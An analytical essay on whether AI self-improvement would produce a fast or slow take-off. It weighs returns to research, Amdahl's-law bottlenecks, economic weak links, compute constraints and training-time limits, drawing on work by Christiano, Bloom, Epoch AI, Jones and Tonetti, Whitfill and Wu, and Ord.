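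Tom Davidson's earlier work on take-off avoids part of the problem by measuring what AI could do rather than what it is allowed to do. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he measures the time between AI that can automate 20% of jobs and AI that can automate all of them. "Can" means that the AI is clever enough in principle, whether or not companies have adapted it to each job. Slow regulators would not affect the result, but what AI could do is much harder to observe than economic output.

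### Steady growth that fails the test

World output can also take off quickly without any jump in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If the AI part starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. Output may then appear to rise suddenly even if technical progress is slow.

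The person who proposed the test replied to that post and worked out the boundary between slow and fast take-off in the simplest case, where AI does the same work as people and total output is the sum of the two. Suppose human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only a little over 1, so the total rose from about 101 to 200 over those four years. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the take-off just counts as slow.

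If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling comes much earlier. It starts when AI output is only 12.5, and total output rises from 112.5 to 225. Over the four years before that, total output grew by only an eighth. This take-off is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew at a steady exponential rate throughout.

The no-acceleration version is therefore not enough for a slow take-off in Christiano's sense. In this simple model, a slow take-off also requires that AI output grow no more than about threefold a year, which means it takes at least seven and a half months to double. If output doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, and the take-off does not meet his definition.

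The real limit could be higher or lower. The reply listed several reasons for a slower take-off, including that people and AIs may produce more together than separately, and that the supply of computers and other capital grows more slowly than AI improves. Take-off could also be faster, because only a small minority of people work on AI research, while a large share of AIs might do so. AI could then speed up its own progress once it matched the output of millions of people, well before it matched billions.

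One participant in the discussion cited Amdahl's law to argue that people and AIs would gain so little from working together that forecasters could ignore such collaboration. Presumably the reasoning is that a slow human partner limits what a fast AI can do, which gives firms a motive to remove the human. This is a surprising use of the law, which rwallace also relied on. A slow step holds an AI back only as long as nobody can remove that step.

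The person who proposed the test had once put the chance of a fast take-off by this definition at 30%. In the reply, the estimate had risen to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability in futures close to the boundary. The label matters little there, because a doubling that takes four years and one month gives people about as much warning as one that takes three years and eleven months, even if only one passes the test.

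### Growth of what?

The reply ultimately accepted that take-off would probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how heavily each measure weights AI research relative to other mental work. The choice of measure matters even more for AI's abilities, which have no market price.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score rather like an IQ. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Over the same years and for many of the same models, the index has risen in a nearly straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially.

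A recent forum post argues that steady gains in scores and exponential growth in time horizons are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. On METR's tasks, each six-percentage-point increase in a model's total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of its time horizon. If a model improved from 20% to 80% in equal steps, a chart of its scores would show steady progress, while its time horizon would double ten times, to about a thousand times its starting value. The logarithm of the time horizon also tracks Epoch's index quite closely.

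Neither chart shows the true size of an improvement. The zero point and unit of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and 150 on a later one, so the index has no meaningful doubling time. Time horizons have a real zero, but a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as able. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a time horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

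The number of minutes assigned to a task also depends on who is timed. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks from METR's own code, so a task that takes an outsider a working day may take an insider less than an hour. Timing insiders instead of outsiders would change all the time horizons, and it would also change their doubling time if the ratio were larger for harder tasks rather than the same for every task.

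Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both start to rise faster in about 2024, but they may not be independent evidence that progress sped up. Around that time, developers released models that reason step by step, and test designers added many tests of that kind of reasoning. The newer tests may separate models of similar ability more sharply than the older ones did, in which case the same real improvement would produce a larger rise on both charts.

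These problems weaken the no-acceleration version most. Whether each doubling takes less time than the last can depend entirely on which measure someone plots, as with Elo points and odds in chess. The same-trend version is less sensitive to this choice, because people can extend the old trend on either chart to predict when a model of a given ability will arrive, then compare that prediction with the actual date.

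Defenders of the no-acceleration version could measure research speed directly, as the number of years the original human team would need to do what the AI does in one year. This measure has a true zero, and a doubling means the same thing at every level. Research speed is also what the chain of subgoals has to keep up with. The every-route version needs a separate measure for each dangerous ability, and neither the index nor the time horizon would show how well an AI can hide what it is doing.

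## Whether each advance needs more work than the last

Economists have found that research gets harder over time in most fields, and they have measured how quickly. It is less clear whether it gets harder quickly enough to slow an AI that does its own research, because all the measurements come from periods when people did most of the work.

### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. It infers that number from spending. If firms spend a billion dollars on research when a highly educated worker earns $100,000 a year, that counts as 10,000 researchers, even if some of the money goes to equipment.

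The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, which held roughly steady between 1971 and 2014 while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 across the paper's industry-wide measures, depending on which spending counts as chip research. For Intel alone it is 347, presumably because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

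Bloom and colleagues found much the same in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The blog Nintil reports that a follow-up in 2020 found a similar pattern outside the United States. On one measure, however, research into cotton yields became more productive between 1969 and 2009, and some cancer research did so for about a decade before it got harder.

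*Must-Read*, a short comment from the American think tank Equitable Growth, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. That is the right question for the subgoal objection, which concerns the work needed for each doubling.

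### What the chip record implies

A growing chain of subgoals would produce steady doublings that take more and more work. But the chain in chip-making has grown quite slowly. The work needed rose 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more than the one before.

That is far below the doubling in computing power that rwallace assumed for designing each new generation. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by its cost, so a computer twice as fast as its predecessor at the same price doesn't raise their total. If engineers relied increasingly on their computers, the total work grew by more than 15% per doubling, and the faster machines did the extra work.

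If the chain really grows by 15% per doubling, it would do little to slow a self-improving AI. If the AI's research speed doubled each time, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, the whole series would take less than five.

Research effort on chips grew only as fast as firms increased their spending, about 7% a year, so chip progress did not accelerate like this. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, a technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β, a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. For chips β is 0.2, so each 1% of progress lowers research productivity by about 0.2%, and increasing effort by 7% a year produces 35% growth a year. For the American economy β is 3.4.

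Once AI does the research, its progress determines how fast research effort grows. In the simplest case, each 1% improvement in the AI raises research effort by 1% and lowers research productivity by β%. Progress accelerates if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1. While people still do the research, growth can be steady in both cases, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

A steep fall in research productivity doesn't show that the chain is growing fast either. Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the American economy, even though β is far lower for chips. Chip firms raised their research effort faster than everyone else, so they used up the easy ideas sooner.

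### Estimates for AI software

Forecasters usually work with the returns to research, r, which in the simplest case is 1 divided by β. This gives an r of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy.

To see how r relates to the chain, suppose r is 2. Doubling the total research effort then doubles the technology twice, so a single doubling needs the total to rise only about 1.4-fold. The next doubling needs another 1.4-fold rise from a higher total, so it takes about 1.4 times as much work. In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power 1/r times as much work as the last. If the AI's research speed doubles each time, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and about 19% more when r is 0.8.

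Epoch AI's researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data, described in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of tests. Their central estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The central estimate supports the position of rwallace, who also used chess as his numerical example.

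For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of progress and the number of people publishing in the field. They started with a wide range of possible values for r and updated it on that single comparison. All four central estimates are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4 and the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

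The table shows what the central estimates would imply for an AI whose research speed doubles with each doubling of capability.

| Field | r | Growth in work per doubling | Next doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.3 | 10 | 5 times as long |
| Chess program | 0.83 | 2.3 | 15% longer |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6% shorter |
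| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 23% shorter |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.2 | 39% shorter |
| Chip density | 5 | 1.15 | 43% shorter |

Some of these figures measure the wrong kind of progress. Research done by AI speeds up when each copy needs less computing power to run or gets better at the work. The image recognition figure instead measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight and does not consider the data strong evidence that software improvements alone could cause runaway growth.

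*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches advanced AI, gives higher estimates from partly the same data. It also makes a rough comparison for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems has typically risen by 28% a year, while the supply of programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year, which would put r at about 4. Forethought says to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

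Forethought also argues that the usual measures leave out much of the progress in AI software, such as new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It thinks each omission could make estimates of r as low as half its true value. Its best guess is therefore that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if AI developers get no more computing power. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to determine whether the estimate of r is above or below 1.

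Most of these estimates attribute all the progress to researchers, although computing power was growing at the same time. If faster computers caused some of it, the estimates of r are too high. A more recent forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, roughly estimates that allowing for computing power at an AI lab cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. It recommends testing the assumptions behind all such estimates with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

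Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for AI research, but the answer may matter less than it seems. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI takes over the research. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about six months when r is 1.2 and about two years when r is 0.8. At the current pace they would take five years. The one-off gain from AI taking over the research would therefore make the same-trend version false in both cases.

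The value of r will also fall as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of hardware allows. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since people are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. That is plausible, but r could fall below 1 long before software reaches the limit.

### Reinvested intelligence

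In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

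In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, but it separates two questions that people easily confuse: whether the process sustains itself, which depends on k, and how fast it grows, which depends largely on how long each round takes.

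Yudkowsky then describes three views of self-improving AI. On one, self-improvement fizzles out because many problems take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts in w units of work might then gain only log(w). If w is 1,000, it gains about 9.97 units (using logarithms to base 2), and reinvesting them raises the gain only to 9.98. On another view, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI would become a growing part of the world economy and speed up its growth gradually. That economy has long reinvested its discoveries, and it has still grown roughly exponentially.

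Yudkowsky expects an explosion. He argues that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, whereas an AI could do all three. He also thinks that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce during human evolution, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

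Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is a good reason not to extend the historical growth rate to AI, but it is little help in estimating how fast the work needed for each advance would grow. His evolutionary argument addresses that question but is weaker. He calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and time is only a rough measure of how much work evolution did. The same steps also might not be equally easy for engineers.

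The philosopher David Thorstad takes the opposite side in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it is extraordinary to claim machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth, and that supporters of this claim have not provided the evidence it needs. He doubts it partly because good ideas get harder to find, as the 18-fold rise in chip research illustrates, and partly because exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement on tasks such as chess.

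Thorstad is right to ask for evidence from people who predict an explosion. But the chip figures don't support him as well as they seem to, because an r of 5 would mean strong acceleration if chips did their own research. Progress in chess looks linear because it is measured in Elo points. When Epoch AI converted Elo points into computing time, it estimated that r was just below 1, which suggests a gentle slowdown. Thorstad's case would be much stronger if AI research turned out to resemble the American economy, where r is about 0.3.

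### Is designing a mind too complex?

The writer Ramez Naam gives a theoretical reason to expect each step to be harder than the last, similar to rwallace's point that solutions tend to be exponentially hard to find. Naam points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find it hard to simulate molecules. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work grows with the square of the problem's size. The essayist Gwern quotes and answers him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

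Naam argues that if designing a mind is similar, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure presumably comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70% of 2. Gwern replies that this makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself and get a new AI that is 100% as intelligent.

In his other, more careful version, Naam thinks that creating a mind with an intelligence of 2 is probably more than twice as hard as creating one with an intelligence of 1, where "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research. One of his readers put several such rules into a spreadsheet, and growth levelled off under nearly all of them. Gwern objects that this result depends on a fixed supply of computing power, which an intelligent AI would try to increase.

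Under the square rule, the total work needed grows with the square of intelligence, so r is 0.5 and each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. This rule alone would make growth linear, as would recalcitrance that rises in step with intelligence, so intelligence would keep growing without levelling off.

The square rule would therefore be enough for the no-acceleration version, but Naam lacks evidence that designing minds follows it. Under his rule, the work grows with intelligence to the power of 2, whereas the central estimates of this exponent for software are between about 0.3 and 1.2.

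Gwern also disputes the use of complexity theory more generally. Its results often apply only to finding exact answers in the worst case, and an AI usually doesn't need exact answers or have to solve the worst case. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It is extremely hard in theory, yet mathematicians have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million places within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

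A small gain in ability can also have large effects. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games (ignoring draws) but 99.8% of five-game matches. Additional neurons also seem to bring diminishing returns. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and nobody would say we are 113 times as good at everything cats do, but we have had an enormously greater effect on the world.

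This is a convincing reply to the view that complexity will keep AI from becoming much more powerful than people. It is a weaker reply to the claim that each gain would take longer than the last, because an AI that needs more computers for its next step still has to get them.

### Why a benchmark's slope cannot settle it

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, September 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI's growing research ability competes with the growing difficulty of the research. It defines a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. A small improvement leads to larger ones over successive rounds of development if this number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

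The formula is R = χa/σ. The recursive gain, a, measures how much a better AI could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, training and deployment into the next AI. It falls if, for example, the AI's code fails its tests. The hardening of the research frontier, σ, measures how much harder each advance makes further progress.

Suppose a 1% improvement in an AI could raise research productivity by 2%, but only half of that gain is realized, and the improvement makes further progress 0.8% harder. Then R is 2 × 0.5 / 0.8, or 1.25, and improvements build on one another. In the simplest case, where research speed doubles whenever capability doubles, R equals r.

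How fast AI is improving does not show whether R is above 1. A lab could double its rate of progress by hiring more researchers or buying more computers, but in Burtsev's basic model this would leave R unchanged, because the difficulty of research would also rise faster. Two labs' models could improve equally quickly on the same benchmark for some time, even if one lab had an R of 0.5 and spent more every year while the other had an R of 1.5 and a constant budget. The first lab's progress would depend on its spending, while the second lab's would speed up by itself.

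The point where R passes 1 is also hard to spot, because just above it improvements reinforce one another so weakly that progress looks like an ordinary speed-up. The time between an improvement and its effect on later research also limits how fast gains can grow, much as delayed neutrons slowed the growth of Fermi's chain reaction. Even with unlimited research effort, a small extra gain can grow at most R-fold per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain doubles at most once every six months.

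Burtsev simulated several cases with a fixed limit on what AI could achieve. In his reference case without feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from roughly human ability to a much higher level. With weak feedback that never lifts R above 1, this takes 53 years. With stronger feedback, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human ability, yet going from human ability to the higher level takes only 12 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, it takes less than half a year. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because he chose the strength of the feedback and the rate of hardening without direct measurements of either.

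In all these cases R eventually falls below 1, because research gets harder without limit as AI approaches the best that current methods allow. The growing chain of subgoals may therefore stop the acceleration only after AI has far surpassed human ability. A breakthrough could also raise the best achievable performance and restart the acceleration.

Progress could still accelerate if improvements spread among many developers, as Hanson expected. In Burtsev's model, R can be below 1 within each lab but above 1 for all the labs together, because one lab's discovery makes the others more productive and their discoveries then help the first.

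To estimate R, researchers would have to measure how much a gain in AI research ability speeds up the next round of development and how much harder that round has become. Burtsev says existing data on AI progress do not separate the two effects.

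## Whether steps that cannot be sped up hold back the rest

An AI could find every advance easy and still have to wait for something slow, such as an experiment or a training run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research. They use recent estimates of the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9, and assume that no other bottleneck emerges. rwallace in effect denied that assumption by citing Amdahl's law.

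### The arithmetic of the 5% subgoal

By Amdahl's law, if a share p of a job becomes N times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N) times faster. If p is 5%, as in rwallace's example, even an infinite N makes the whole job only about 1.05 times faster. If p is 95%, an infinite N makes the job 20 times faster.

The law supported rwallace's argument because he applied it to a breakthrough in one small part of a problem. People who expect a fast take-off expect AI to do nearly all of the research, and in that case the same law allows very large gains. AI does not do that much yet. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that 26% had taken no time, the work as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

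If a fixed share of the work cannot be sped up, the AI's speed has a permanent limit, and the growing amount of work per advance can eventually offset the AI's speed advantage. Suppose a team of people would need a year for the next doubling of capability, every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and 5% of the work always goes at the team's pace. An AI that does everything else instantly is 20 times as fast as the team. Its first doubling takes 18 days, its eighth ten months, and its ninth more than a year. The slow steps therefore bring progress back to the old pace, but only after about two and a half years, when the AI is already 256 times as capable as it was at the start.

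A better AI will probably take over some of the slow steps as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 1, every doubling of the technology halves that share and so doubles the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. Research speed could then keep doubling along with capability, and progress would accelerate as long as each doubling took less than twice as much work as the one before. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

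Slow steps can restrain an AI for long only if new ones keep appearing as it gets rid of the old ones. There is some reason to expect this, because a minor step becomes important once everything around it speeds up. If a 100-hour job includes an hour of waiting for a colleague's approval, and the other 99 hours shrink to one, the wait becomes half the job. This fits rwallace's picture of subgoals that never run out. But the job now takes two hours, so it is already 50 times as fast. A step that took up little of the original time still allows a large speedup, so the new slow steps would have to be about as large as the old ones to keep progress near the existing trend.

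### Weak links in the economy

Amdahl's law treats every step as indispensable. Economists also consider cases where more of one input partly makes up for less of another, and they measure how easily it does so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, which means enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and even an infinite amount of one, with a fixed amount of the other, yields only finite output.

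Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 paper, treating AI as a form of automation that can also produce new ideas. They concluded that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on that work and calls the slow tasks "weak links".

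In one of their examples, machines become infinitely productive at everything software now does. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and total output would rise by about 2% if σ is 0.5, or by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. In general, if a share s of the economy becomes infinitely productive, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) to the power σ/(1 − σ). When σ is 0.5, this gives the same figures as Amdahl's law.

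They also consider infinitely productive AI that does half of all paid work, accounting for a third of output. With σ at 0.3, total output would rise by less than a fifth if the rest of the economy stayed exactly as it was. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, output in the same model would rise by almost half.

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ partly on studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines. They also point to the history of computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This can happen when something becomes so abundant that its price falls faster than its use grows, as we should expect if computers and people are complements.

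These are good reasons to doubt that clever software alone would quickly transform the whole economy, but much weaker reasons to expect AI research to be slow, because software makes up far more than 2% of the work in an AI lab.

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly weak links disappear, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its subsequent productivity growth.

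The economists call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. They estimate that in private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was only half their estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Their simulations of the future include a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3% of tasks to people.

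Growth is much faster if machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. It passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the economists set at 0.5% a year. These figures come from a March 2026 version marked as preliminary. Even the extreme case takes decades, which is too long to count as a fast take-off.

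### Do the economy's weak links slow AI research?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about a slightly earlier version of this model, accepts the historical analysis as reasonable but disputes the forecasts. In the model, new ideas improve work on all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them up.

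The essay also objects that the model has no separate feedback loop for AI. In the model, ideas of every kind raise output, and some of that output pays for research that produces more ideas of every kind. Anything that slows the economy as a whole therefore slows AI research too. Jones and Tonetti expect that people may still be rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes several decades from now. Those jobs may well be weak links in the economy, but an AI lab can run its next experiment without automating them.

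This objection makes the model a poor guide to whether AI could improve itself quickly, although a lab that needed more chips or electricity would still depend on the wider economy. The model is still useful for studying how soon a powerful AI would make everyone richer.

The speed of automation is also open to dispute. In private business, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve what remains in about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, halving would take about 17 years. These rates come from a time when most machines did one kind of job, and the industry data end by 2023. An AI that can learn most jobs might take over many of the remaining tasks at nearly the same time. The value of σ would then matter much less, because few slow human tasks would be left to slow the rest.

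A small change in the automation rate can determine whether growth in the model explodes. When the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes only if a measure of the feedback, Φ, is above 1. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. By their approximate formula, automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7% would lift the private business figure above 1. Growth would still accelerate very slowly at first, since even with a Φ of about 2, an explosion takes some 40 years.

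*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. It concedes that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. So the critics have given good reasons not to rely on the slow forecast, but they have not produced a fast forecast of their own.

### Computing power for experiments

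Inside an AI lab, the most disputed bottleneck is computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and making more chips and building data centers takes years.

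The benefit of a thousand times as many researchers also depends on σ, here between researchers and computing power. The table shows how much effective research increases if computing power stays the same and both inputs start out equally important.

| σ between researchers and computing power | Relationship | Research effort with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Substitutes | 330 times as much |
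| 1 | Borderline | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 times as much |
| 0.1 | Almost perfect complements | 1.1 times as much |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how much more computing power per employee companies used when computing became cheaper relative to wages. The data cover spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

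Their estimate of σ depended on how they measured computing. When they measured computing power directly, σ came out at 2.58, so researchers and computers are good substitutes. When they measured the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ came out at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

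The answers differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models need 100 times as much of it. An experiment at the largest scale then costs ten times as much as it used to. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. They appear to have been switching to a cheaper substitute if we count computing power, but paying more for something they couldn't do without if we count large experiments.

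If researchers and computing power are substitutes, self-improvement through better software alone can produce explosive growth, provided the returns to research are high enough. If they are complements, it can do so only if each advance makes the next so much easier that even a fixed team of people would produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which answer is right. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. The ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same throughout the data, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

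It is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. A lab that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this speeds up progress but doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think this could happen, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. But they warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, and they call for more data.

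One argument that many more researchers could bring large gains is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. I think most people would agree, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up dramatically. With σ at 0.5 and equal starting weights, a tenth of the researchers would reduce research effort by about 80%, while ten times as many would raise it by only about 80%.

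Other inputs could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, the computing power that runs AI researchers and the computing power that trains new models. A lab with excellent algorithms but too little computing power for training could still be slow to turn them into a better AI.

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Recent gains in mathematics and coding have relied less on such data, because a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research suits this approach fairly well, since an AI can quickly test many changes to its own software. Biology suits it less, because answers often require slow and costly work in the physical world.

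Large experiments are probably the best candidate for keeping progress close to the existing trend. If they are as indispensable as the second estimate suggests, suddenly adding a million AI researchers would barely change the pace, which would still depend on how fast companies add computers. That would cancel most of the one-off gain from replacing human researchers, as the same-trend version requires.

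### The time each round takes

Some steps take a certain amount of time no matter how many computers are available. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if rounds of self-improvement shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and capability rises without limit over those rounds.

If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier series of doublings that finished in two years, capability reaches infinity by a fixed date even if every round adds only the same small amount. But suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. The first hundred rounds take just over five years and the first million about fourteen, and the total time grows without limit. Capability then never becomes infinite by a fixed date, however large the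 gain in each round.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round could shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that print chips can take decades, and finding better ways to train a large model takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from such quick rounds to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

This result rules out only growth that reaches an asymptote. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching one, as the earlier example of monthly rounds showed. Ord finds a milder course quite plausible, in which each round brings the same percentage gain. Growth would begin at the human exponential rate, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential rate and finally level off. He warns that a one-off gain in speed could make AI research dangerously fast even if the shape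 of the curve doesn't change.

For a take-off in hours or weeks, training time is a more serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. A take-off that needed several new models, each trained from scratch for that long, would take most of a year even if the AI did all its thinking instantly.

An AI could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding more efficient ways to train. If training became ten times as efficient, a lab could reach the same capability in nine days instead of three months, but it would give up the better model it could have trained in the full three months. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go. For now, a take-off within weeks would probably have to come from upgrades to an existing model or from one unusually large jump.

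### Insights that come in sequence

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses Amdahl's law to argue that new ideas are the slow step. Liang's model divides a task into small decisions. An AI can handle the routine ones from what it already knows, but a person has to supply the novel ones. If a fixed share of decisions is novel, doubling the size of a task roughly doubles the human effort it needs. A better AI reduces the human effort per task, but that effort still grows in proportion to the task's size.

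Liang argues that each research breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so adding more AI agents cannot shorten the chain. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight, science can become at most about ten times faster. That would fit a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years.

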